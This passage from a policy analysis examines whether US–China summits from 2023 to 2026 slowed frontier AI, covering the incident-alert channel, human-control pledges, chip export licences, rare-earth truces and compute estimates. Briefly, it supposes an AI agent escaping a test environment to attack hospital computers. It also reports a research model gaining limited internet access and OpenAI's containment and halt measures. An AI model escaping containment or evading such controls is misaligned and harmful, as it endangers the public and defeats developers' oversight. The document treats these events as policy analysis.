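| Dialogue round due in November 2026 (officials) | No announced result | Bessent described the agenda in advance |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | Bessent reported an agreement; in the Chinese account, Xi makes a more general appeal |

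Nothing in the middle column restricts which models a developer may train, how much compute it may use or how far it may automate its research.

### From Geneva to Busan

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials held the first round in Geneva the following May and issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. That objection concerned the pace of development in a way, since chip restrictions slow Chinese developers down, but China wanted fewer restrictions.

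Six months later Biden and Xi met in Lima, and both governments reported that the presidents had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement.

The Lima statement is the clearest commitment in the record, because it covers a specific decision, whether to launch nuclear weapons, and both sides published it in almost the same words. It restricts where a government may use AI but not how capable AI may become, so both countries could keep the promise while their companies doubled the speed of progress. The two governments also gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make the launch decision.

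The two sides then held no formal talks on AI risks for well over a year. Trade dominated the meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Xi mentioned AI as one of several areas where the countries could cooperate, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. The White House's fact sheet covered fentanyl, soybeans, tariffs and rare earths, but included no commitment on AI models.

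### Beijing: an agreement to talk

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and would set up an intergovernmental dialogue, but gave no details. The White House did not announce the dialogue at first, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called talks on "AI protocols" one of the three most important achievements of the meeting.

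Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader, a "race to the top" on safety in which both countries would "check brakes before setting off".

These could be two different conversations. Keeping strong models away from terrorists wouldn't necessarily slow a developer. It might only give the developer a reason to release fewer models, and the public capability indices would then fall further behind the research.

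Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about four months. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September, during the eighth round of consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

So AI had become an item in trade talks. In Geneva, diplomats and national security officials had represented the two countries. Trade negotiators can offer each other more in exchange for a concession, which could help if the countries ever wanted to bargain over limits. But they are unlikely to know how to define research compute, and a tariff dispute could now delay the safety talks.

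### Washington: the two texts

On Sunday 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the following Saturday, both governments had published their agreement to set up such a channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two texts side by side.

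| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
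| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording together, which makes the Washington agreement firmer than the one in Beijing. The dialogue commits the two sides to meet and exchange views, but neither has to change anything.

The name is an exception. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to The Next Web's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). But the State Council wrote "AI" throughout, and so did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The word itself matters little, but the White House had reported a Chinese commitment that Chinese officials did not follow in their own announcement. That is a reason to read both governments'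 texts before believing either side's account of a summit.

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

### What the incident channel is for

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and starts breaking into hospital computers in China. Chinese officials can see that the attack comes from American servers, but they can't tell whether a company has lost control of a model or the US government has ordered an attack. If Washington quickly told them which model it was and how to block it, they would have less reason to retaliate.

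The example is invented. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in July was similar but did not become an international matter. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, had warned in May that governments could mistake malfunctioning AI systems for deliberate attacks.

Little is known about how the channel will work. Neither government has defined an incident or explained what each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November, Bessent had added that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. But nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

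Governments may also be reluctant to use it, because sending a warning means admitting that one of their companies has lost control of a model and revealing something about what the model can do. No published rule requires them to send one.

Outside experts have proposed designs meant to limit these drawbacks. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel for technical information only, with "no enforceable commitments". The two sides would use it for routine exchanges so that it works in an emergency, and would handle hostile acts by states elsewhere.

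Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Based on such precedents, they argue that the two countries can keep a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis.

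Even a well-designed channel would not directly affect the speed of research, since governments would use it to report accidents after they happen. Indirectly, it could slow research or speed it up. A government that learned of a dangerous accident it would not otherwise have heard about might impose limits on its own developers. But officials who trust the channel to help contain accidents may feel safer letting developers go fast. Nobody has evidence on which effect would be larger.

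### Trump's guardrails and Xi's "human control"

Trump and Xi took different positions in public. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is" (The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026)). The newspaper interpreted this as opposition to new guardrails, which is more plausible than a literal call for a halt because Trump had long argued for unfettered development to preserve America's lead.

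Trump also said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". This seems to rule out an international body that sets limits, at least under the current administration. The two governments could still each limit their own companies, but Trump had shown no interest in that either.

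Xi's phrase "always under human control" does not necessarily limit the pace of AI development, because people can control a system that improves very quickly. But a government that applied the phrase to AI research as well would have to forbid full recursive self-improvement, which would limit the pace.

But Xi did not draw this conclusion in public, and China's complaints about American export controls suggest the opposite. Chinese officials object to those controls because they constrain Chinese companies.

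### The November dialogue and Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the most detailed description so far of what the dialogue would cover. According to The Straits Times, he expected each side to share its methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge.

The exchange on testing has the most bearing on the pace of AI. Any cap on speed would need an agreed way to measure progress, and governments that test models in similar ways could more easily settle on one. They would still have to agree to use it to set a limit. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans for the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. As of 17 November, the next round had yet to take place, and it is unclear whether officials met before the end of the month.

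Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 20 November, Bessent said on American television that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, and called this one of the trip's main achievements (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)).

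The Chinese account differs. In Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to step up contacts, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The passage on AI does not mention the military, and it presents Xi's view of what the countries should do, not a joint decision. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which might still include a written commitment on military AI.

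Bessent's version is wider than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions that use AI, while Lima covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because it says humans will be "involved" rather than in control. An officer who spends ten seconds approving a target that a model has chosen is involved in the decision, but it would be harder to say that the officer controls it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work in practice. Like the Lima statement, the pledge concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit how fast companies develop it.

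### Progress before and after each meeting

If the meetings had slowed frontier AI anyway, signs of it might appear in the models that followed. The next table lists the dates of the talks alongside notable models and measured changes in the pace of AI development.

| Meeting | What happened in frontier AI around that time |
|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o the day before. On Epoch AI's index, progress had nearly doubled in speed from about April |
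| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Within five weeks OpenAI released the full version of o1 and announced o3 |
| Busan, 30 October 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 appeared within four weeks. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast after October |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | Anthropic had introduced Mythos that spring. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set a record of 169 on Epoch AI's index |
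| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and raised the record to 174. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Two weeks of data are too few to tell |

Record scores show no slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that they rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, a period that includes the meetings in Lima, Busan and Beijing. After the Washington meeting, the record rose by five points in roughly two months, which would have taken more than four months at the earlier pace.

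Two of the best-documented accelerations in AI, the one on Epoch AI's index in 2024 and the one at Anthropic in late 2025, began within weeks of a US–China meeting. The timing is weak evidence that the meetings affected the pace, and the diplomacy in Geneva is unlikely to have made OpenAI's researchers more productive. If progress had slowed after those meetings, somebody would probably have credited the diplomats, but the evidence would have been just as weak.

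### Why the comparison cannot settle the matter

There is no unaffected group of developers to compare against when judging whether US–China agreements changed the pace of frontier AI development. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and developers elsewhere buy the same chips and learn from the same published research, so a slowdown in the two countries would probably affect them too.

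There are also very few meetings to study. Trump or Biden met Xi in Lima, Busan, Beijing and Washington early enough to leave at least two months of data. Suppose that these meetings have no effect, and that progress in the following months is equally likely to be a little faster or a little slower than before. The chance of a slowdown after all four is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

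so even a perfect record would narrowly miss the 5% that researchers conventionally require. The timing isn't random either. Presidents put AI on the agenda in 2026 largely because it was advancing so quickly, so the meetings tend to fall in periods of fast progress. That could hide a small slowing effect.

A summit would take a long time to change the models that companies release. A government would have to turn the agreement into a rule, and a company would have to apply the rule and then spend months training a model under it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 45 days after the Washington summit ended, so it had almost certainly trained most of the model beforehand. If the summit had produced a rule, the first models to reflect it would probably have come out in 2027.

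By then, the companies' own decisions will have made any change in pace harder to explain. In September, Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and OpenAI stopped some of its work. In November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model. If progress is slower in early 2027, there will be several possible explanations unrelated to the presidents.

The texts of the agreements are better evidence than the index. Nothing in them reduces compute, restricts methods or takes researchers off their work, so they could not have directly slowed AI development.

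An indirect effect is harder to rule out. According to ABC News, American AI executives cite competition with Chinese firms as a main reason for hurrying, so talks that made a company worry less about China could in principle have led it to take more time. But Amodei's September announcement came before the Washington summit, and in it he still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

### A real stop: OpenAI's two pauses

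OpenAI's pauses are a useful comparison because developers did stop some work. On 18 August 2026, the company announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, according to an Axios report that month on OpenAI's plans to rewrite its safety rules. The announcement came four weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, but the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

The second pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. When training resumed, it did so under new conditions:

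- Frontier training has no live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment.
- A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- Staff must review a model before it moves from research to use inside the company, and again before release.

OpenAI did not need anyone else's agreement for any of this, because it discovered the problem itself, it had the authority to stop the work, and its own staff carried out the order. Altman wrote on social media that month that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness."

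The second pause shows how a before-and-after test can mislead. OpenAI stopped because a model had got onto the internet. But it stopped on the day that Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan, remained stopped throughout Xi's visit, and resumed six days after the visit ended, so an analyst who knew only the dates might have concluded that the presidents had arranged the pause.

The pauses also show that a capability index can miss a real interruption in development. They lasted about 25 days in total. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped on those days, which it did not, the company would have lost about one index point at a pace of 14 points a year, or about two at 28. A loss that small would be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation in scores, and OpenAI roughly tied the record within seven weeks of resuming. If a definite stop at one of the two leading companies doesn't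 show up on an index, the absence of a visible effect from the summits is weak evidence that they had none.

It is also unclear whether an accident like the one in September would call for a message through the new US–China channel. The model reached the outside world only in a limited way, and neither government has said how serious an incident must be before it warns the other.

### Could the talks lead to limits?

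Some observers think these agreements could lead to further cooperation. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told ThePrint that both sides want to be able to manage a cross-border crisis, and that the Chinese side has expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Samm Sacks of New America, another Washington think tank, expected limited results but said a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Concordia AI thought in May that the renewed dialogue could "pave the way for more substantive breakthroughs", depending on its agenda and who takes part.

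Several Chinese specialists have suggested how this might happen. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would extend the Lima statement to other nuclear powers and add detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on "red lines" instead. He also wants them to assess non-military risks, including loss of control over AI agents. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential think tank in Beijing, argues that only the United States and China have the resources and standing to lead other countries towards an effective system of AI governance.

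The Lima statement gives this view some support. The Geneva talks seemed to achieve nothing at the time, but the clearest commitment on the list followed six months later. However, this is only one example, and the presidents were promising something they probably intended to do anyway. A limit on research compute would require companies to give up something they badly want.

Other experts would deliberately keep the talks modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes frequent meetings between government technical experts, who would share research and plans for assessing and reducing risks but would not bargain over concessions. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might come later, after the two countries had rebuilt a minimum of trust, and any talks about export controls or common regulation would proceed separately. This would make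 a dispute about chips less likely to end the conversation about accidents, but it would leave the people who understand the risks with nothing to trade.

Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to evaluate safety and exercises in which both sides rehearse an AI emergency. Her position is closer to that of Brookings than to that of people who hope for a grand agreement.

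Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favours exchanges on incidents and testing, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. Such a refusal would be a serious obstacle to pacing, because American companies and think tanks have written most of the detailed proposals.

More sceptical analysts expect little to change. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals in Beijing and predicts that future meetings will manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

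Hopeful and cautious observers largely agree that officials should next exchange information about accidents and tests. They disagree more about whether limits should ever follow, and neither group has a good answer to how slowly talks move compared with AI development. At 14 points a year, the best models improved by some 33 points in the about 28 months between the Geneva talks and the next official AI dialogue. Amodei's September warning concerned the next 6 to 12 months. If trust grows as slowly as it has since 2023, the models that a limit was supposed to delay will exist before the two governments are ready to discuss the limit.

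A serious accident could speed up the diplomacy, as one sped up OpenAI's decision to stop. Without one, progress would show in small practical steps. Trump and Xi may meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If their governments agree on what counts as an incident, name the officials who will answer the messages, and choose some tests that both will run, they will have started to build what a limit would require. Another promise to exchange views would add almost nothing to what they agreed in September.

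## Chips and minerals: summit bargains that change what developers can build with

In Busan in October 2025, Trump and Xi suspended several new export controls for a year, including Chinese controls on minerals that chipmakers need. They agreed on nothing about AI, but a trade bargain like this can still change how many chips a developer gets. So summits plausibly affect the pace of AI more through trade than through their AI clauses.

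The record only partly supports the idea that summit bargains change what developers can build with. The presidents have bargained over minerals and tariffs, but the main decisions about AI chips came from one government acting alone. Most of the chips Washington licensed for China also seem never to have arrived.

### From an export licence to a better model

A licence only permits a sale. Before it can affect research, the manufacturer has to ship the chips, the buyer's government has to let them in, and the buyer has to install them. The history of Nvidia's H200 shows how long this can take. The last three rows of the table are rough assumptions.

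| Step | Date or delay |
|---|---|
| Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China | 8 December 2025 |
| The Commerce Department changes its licensing rule | 13 January 2026 |
| Nvidia makes its first, very few deliveries | By mid-July 2026 |
| China starts to admit larger numbers, case by case | August 2026 |
| Buyers install the chips | One to three months |
| Researchers run experiments and train a large model on them | Three months or more |
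| The developer tests and releases the model | Several weeks or more |

On this schedule, chips that arrived in August began to help with experiments in the autumn. The first models trained on them would come out in early 2027, more than a year after Trump's announcement.

Controls also work slowly. Refusing an export licence blocks new chips at once, but a developer can run its existing chips for years. An export ban therefore reduces the growth of compute, and with it the acceleration of AI progress, well before it reduces the speed of progress.

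### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration halted sales there in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of negotiations over rare-earth magnets. If so, trade talks changed the supply of chips, but officials conducted them, not the presidents.

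The H200 performs almost seven times as many operations per second as the H20. Trump approved its sale to China less than six weeks after Busan, though not as part of the published bargain. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, then began to consider applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Chinese buyers could receive at most half as many chips as American buyers, and the US government would take up to 25% of the revenue (Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*). Buyers also had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales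 of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

Nvidia's H200 chips were slow to reach China. In late February, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but no chips had been delivered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, described the number shipped by mid-July as "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Yet Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told the technology news site The Information.

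The main obstacle was in Beijing. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that China's leading AI firms wanted the chips for work that domestic chips could not do, while security officials feared dependence on American technology. Aidan Powers-Riggs adds in the same forum that relying on chips made in Taiwan is even more awkward for China's leaders.

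The presidents did not resolve this in May. CSIS reports that, according to the US trade representative, they did not discuss chip export controls at all. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to Beijing's growing confidence in its own chip industry. In August, China let in the first sizeable deliveries of H200 chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

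Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). It announced the halt on 17 November, two days before the Shenzhen meeting and shortly after the main advocate of the sales, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, so it might try to resume the sales. Washington still bans sales of Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips to China, and none of the summits changed that.

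### Rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in products such as magnets, lasers and electronics. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it. Since April 2025, Chinese exporters of seven of these metals have needed a licence for each shipment. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which go into high-performance magnets, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

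In October 2025 China added five more metals to its export controls and extended the controls to foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths. Officials would also review exports used to make advanced chips case by case. Under these rules, a Taiwanese chip factory or a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines could have needed Beijing's permission for some of its business.

When the presidents met in Busan, China agreed to pause the October measures for a year, and Washington agreed to pause its Affiliates Rule, which would have extended American export restrictions on blacklisted companies to the firms they own. The agreement did not cover the April licensing system, which remains in force.

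The pause was due to end in November 2026. Around the Washington summit, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to extend their trade truce by two months, while putting off disputes over technology restrictions (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026)). On 9 November, China extended its pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the American pause to the same date.

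China had paused a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which the semiconductor industry uses. It separately extended that pause until 27 January but kept its ban on exports for American military use, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports.

Permission and delivery differ for minerals too. American officials complained in September that rare-earth deliveries were falling short of what China had promised.

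The mineral truce is the best evidence that summits affect AI through trade, but it probably helps keep AI development fast because it removes a threat to chipmaking. Suppose a mineral shortage had reduced the growth of American developers' compute from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold in a year. They would have ended the year with 24% less compute. Their software progress would then have been about 12% slower, using the formula from the first section, in which progress rises with research compute to the power of 0.45. The size of this shortage is hypothetical, and stockpiles could have prevented one for a while.

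### What the presidents settled

| Decision | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop H20 sales, then allow them again (April–July 2025) | Washington, the second time during trade talks | Washington replaced the policy with the H200 rule |
| Pause the October rare-earth controls | Trump and Xi, in Busan | Pause runs to 10 January 2027 |
| Pause the Affiliates Rule | Trump and Xi, in Busan | Pause runs to 10 January 2027 |
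| Allow H200 sales (December 2025) | Washington | Licences granted, few of the chips delivered |
| Hold up H200 deliveries (first half of 2026) | Beijing | Partly relaxed in August |
| Stop H200 shipments (November 2026) | Nvidia | Shipments stopped |
| Restrict Chinese firms' use of chips abroad (November 2026) | Washington | In force since 19 November |

The truce may also influence decisions that look unilateral. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that when Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. CSIS notes that in late 2025 the administration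 had also paused planned sanctions over Chinese hacking of telephone networks, partly because officials feared endangering the trade deal.

This restraint has limits. Trump's administration issued the rule on chips abroad on the day he left for Asia in November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent, who leads the Treasury, is also one of the main negotiators with China. So the administration doesn't divide neatly into negotiators who want looser controls and security officials who want tighter ones.

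Congress could limit what a president can offer at a summit. One proposal in the Senate would let Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China.

### How many chips reached Chinese developers

The available figures measure different things, and they come from people with an interest in the answer.

| Figure | How it was produced | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 million chips requested, more than 879,000 approved | Count of licence records for Nvidia and AMD | Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee that published them, warns against selling China chips freely |
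| $2.4 billion of licensed chips sold in one quarter | Nvidia's accounts | Nvidia profits from sales but has to report revenue accurately |
| "Potentially millions of chips" | A letter to the commerce secretary | John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, opposed the H200 decision |
| $44–62 billion of Nvidia revenue at risk next year | A forecast of the effect of the November rule | The investment bank Jefferies sells research to investors |

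Mast released the licence records on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the government had granted the approvals in about six months. Moolenaar (2025) worried about the potential scale of the sales, and an application for 3.4 million chips suggests this worry was reasonable. But the applications and approvals don't show how many chips arrived.

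If an H200 costs $25,000 to $30,000, the $2.4 billion in Nvidia revenue would pay for roughly 80,000 to 96,000 of them, about a tenth of the number approved. The true number may be lower, since the revenue could include other equipment. Some of the chips may also be in data centres outside the mainland, though this makes little difference to a researcher in Beijing who uses them over the internet.

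### From extra chips to a change in speed

None of these figures shows how much faster Chinese AI would improve. For a rough estimate, let $K$ be the compute Chinese developers already use for research, $\Delta K$ the compute they gain, and hold research labour constant. By the same formula as before,

$$\frac{\text{new speed}}{\text{old speed}} = \left(\frac{K+\Delta K}{K}\right)^{0.45}$$

Suppose that Chinese developers have research compute equal to one million H200s, and that it would grow 3.3-fold a year without the sale. Both numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Suppose also that all the extra chips arrive on one day and are used for research, and that no more sales follow. The last column shows how far ahead of schedule Chinese developers would be a year later.

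| Extra chips | Increase in research compute | Initial increase in speed | Time gained after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000, roughly the number delivered | 9% | 4% | 9 days |
| 879,000, the number approved | 88% | 33% | 2.4 months |
| 3.4 million, the number requested | 340% | 95% | 7.5 months |

The speedup fades because the rest of the stock grows. After a year, the 879,000 chips would add only 27% to the compute developers would otherwise have and would raise the speed by 11%.

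The result depends heavily on how many chips Chinese developers started with. The approved chips would gain them about 1.3 months if they began with the equivalent of two million H200s, and about 4.4 months if they began with half a million. The calculation leaves out final training runs, which could grow with the extra chips, and it overstates the effect if companies use many of the chips to serve customers.

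Even so, the difference between licensed and delivered chips is much larger than these uncertainties. CSIS puts the American lead in frontier models at "mere months", so a gain of 2.4 months would matter a great deal, while a gain of nine days would not show up on any current measure of pace.

### Rented and smuggled chips

Chinese developers can also rent chips in other countries, which made the November rule potentially more important than the H200 licences. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.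 An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

That is far below the size of a frontier training cluster. At the rate used earlier for an H100, which does arithmetic about as fast, 760 chips would take around ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. The rule adds together the chips in linked data centres to stop developers from splitting the work between sites.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Beijing had told buyers to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, where Washington has now made them harder to use.

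At the third-quarter rate, licensed sales would bring Nvidia $9.6 billion a year. Jefferies forecasts that about five to six times as much revenue is at risk. Lost revenue is only a rough guide to lost Chinese compute, because the government may grant licences and Chinese customers might switch to other companies' chips. Still, judging by the forecast, one government's rule could affect China's compute more than the H200 sales did.

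Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, but does not explain what the signs are. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. Renting the chips there was often legal before November, so the signs don't prove smuggling.

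Smuggling means moving the chips themselves to a forbidden buyer. A shell company might order servers, declare a false destination and send them to China. Mast's committee says the licence records show that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of its Chinese sales.

Enforcement can take a year or more, which can be enough time to train several models. In the Megaspeed case, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Singapore has since confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia.

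Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

Smuggling and renting also change the value of a summit bargain over chips. If Chinese developers already have many unrecorded chips, $K$ is larger than it looks, so licensed sales add proportionally less, and a promise to restrict chips would limit the developers less than the trade figures imply.

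### Whether chip sales speed up AI

More compute would almost certainly speed up Chinese developers in the short term. They are short of it, and Lee's account suggests that they have no good domestic alternative for some kinds of work. The best argument for controls is that they restrict the input that is hardest to replace.

The longer-term effect is less certain if, as Huang argues, controls push China to build its own chip industry. Chinese officials seem to agree with him. According to Technopolis News, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says Beijing refused most H200s because it would rather build demand for Chinese chips. If Huang and the officials are right, sales make Chinese AI advance faster now but accelerate less later, and controls do the opposite.

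However, this argument gives Washington's choice too much weight. Beijing held up the H200 even when American officials were eager to license it, so China's drive for self-sufficiency continued regardless. Separately, the United States has kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, since 2019. The chipmakers have turned to second-hand machines of an older type, according to Asia Times (2026). Even if demand for domestic chips funds new factories, they can't quickly find a substitute for the advanced ones.

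Shortages can also encourage better methods. Asia Times describes how Chinese firms save compute through distillation and by using models that use only part of their network for each query. When these firms publish such methods, American developers can apply them on far more chips, so controls on China could help the frontier advance. But developers also need chips to discover methods, and a severe shortage would probably slow China's progress more than the resulting methods would speed it up.

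There is little evidence that restricting chip sales to China gives American companies time for safety work. They accelerated in 2025 and 2026 while controls on the best chips were in force. If sales bring Chinese rivals closer, American executives have more reason to rush. Controls that widen the lead could let companies slow down, but they may use the lead to pull further ahead instead.

Finally, Nvidia can sell the chips it doesn't sell to China to somebody else. Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia in Huang's absence, said a backlog of orders for newer chips would protect the company's revenue from the November rule. If American developers buy the extra chips, a control that slows China down could widen the gap between the two countries and also speed up frontier AI, since the best American models set the frontier.

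## Why each government would keep or break a slowdown

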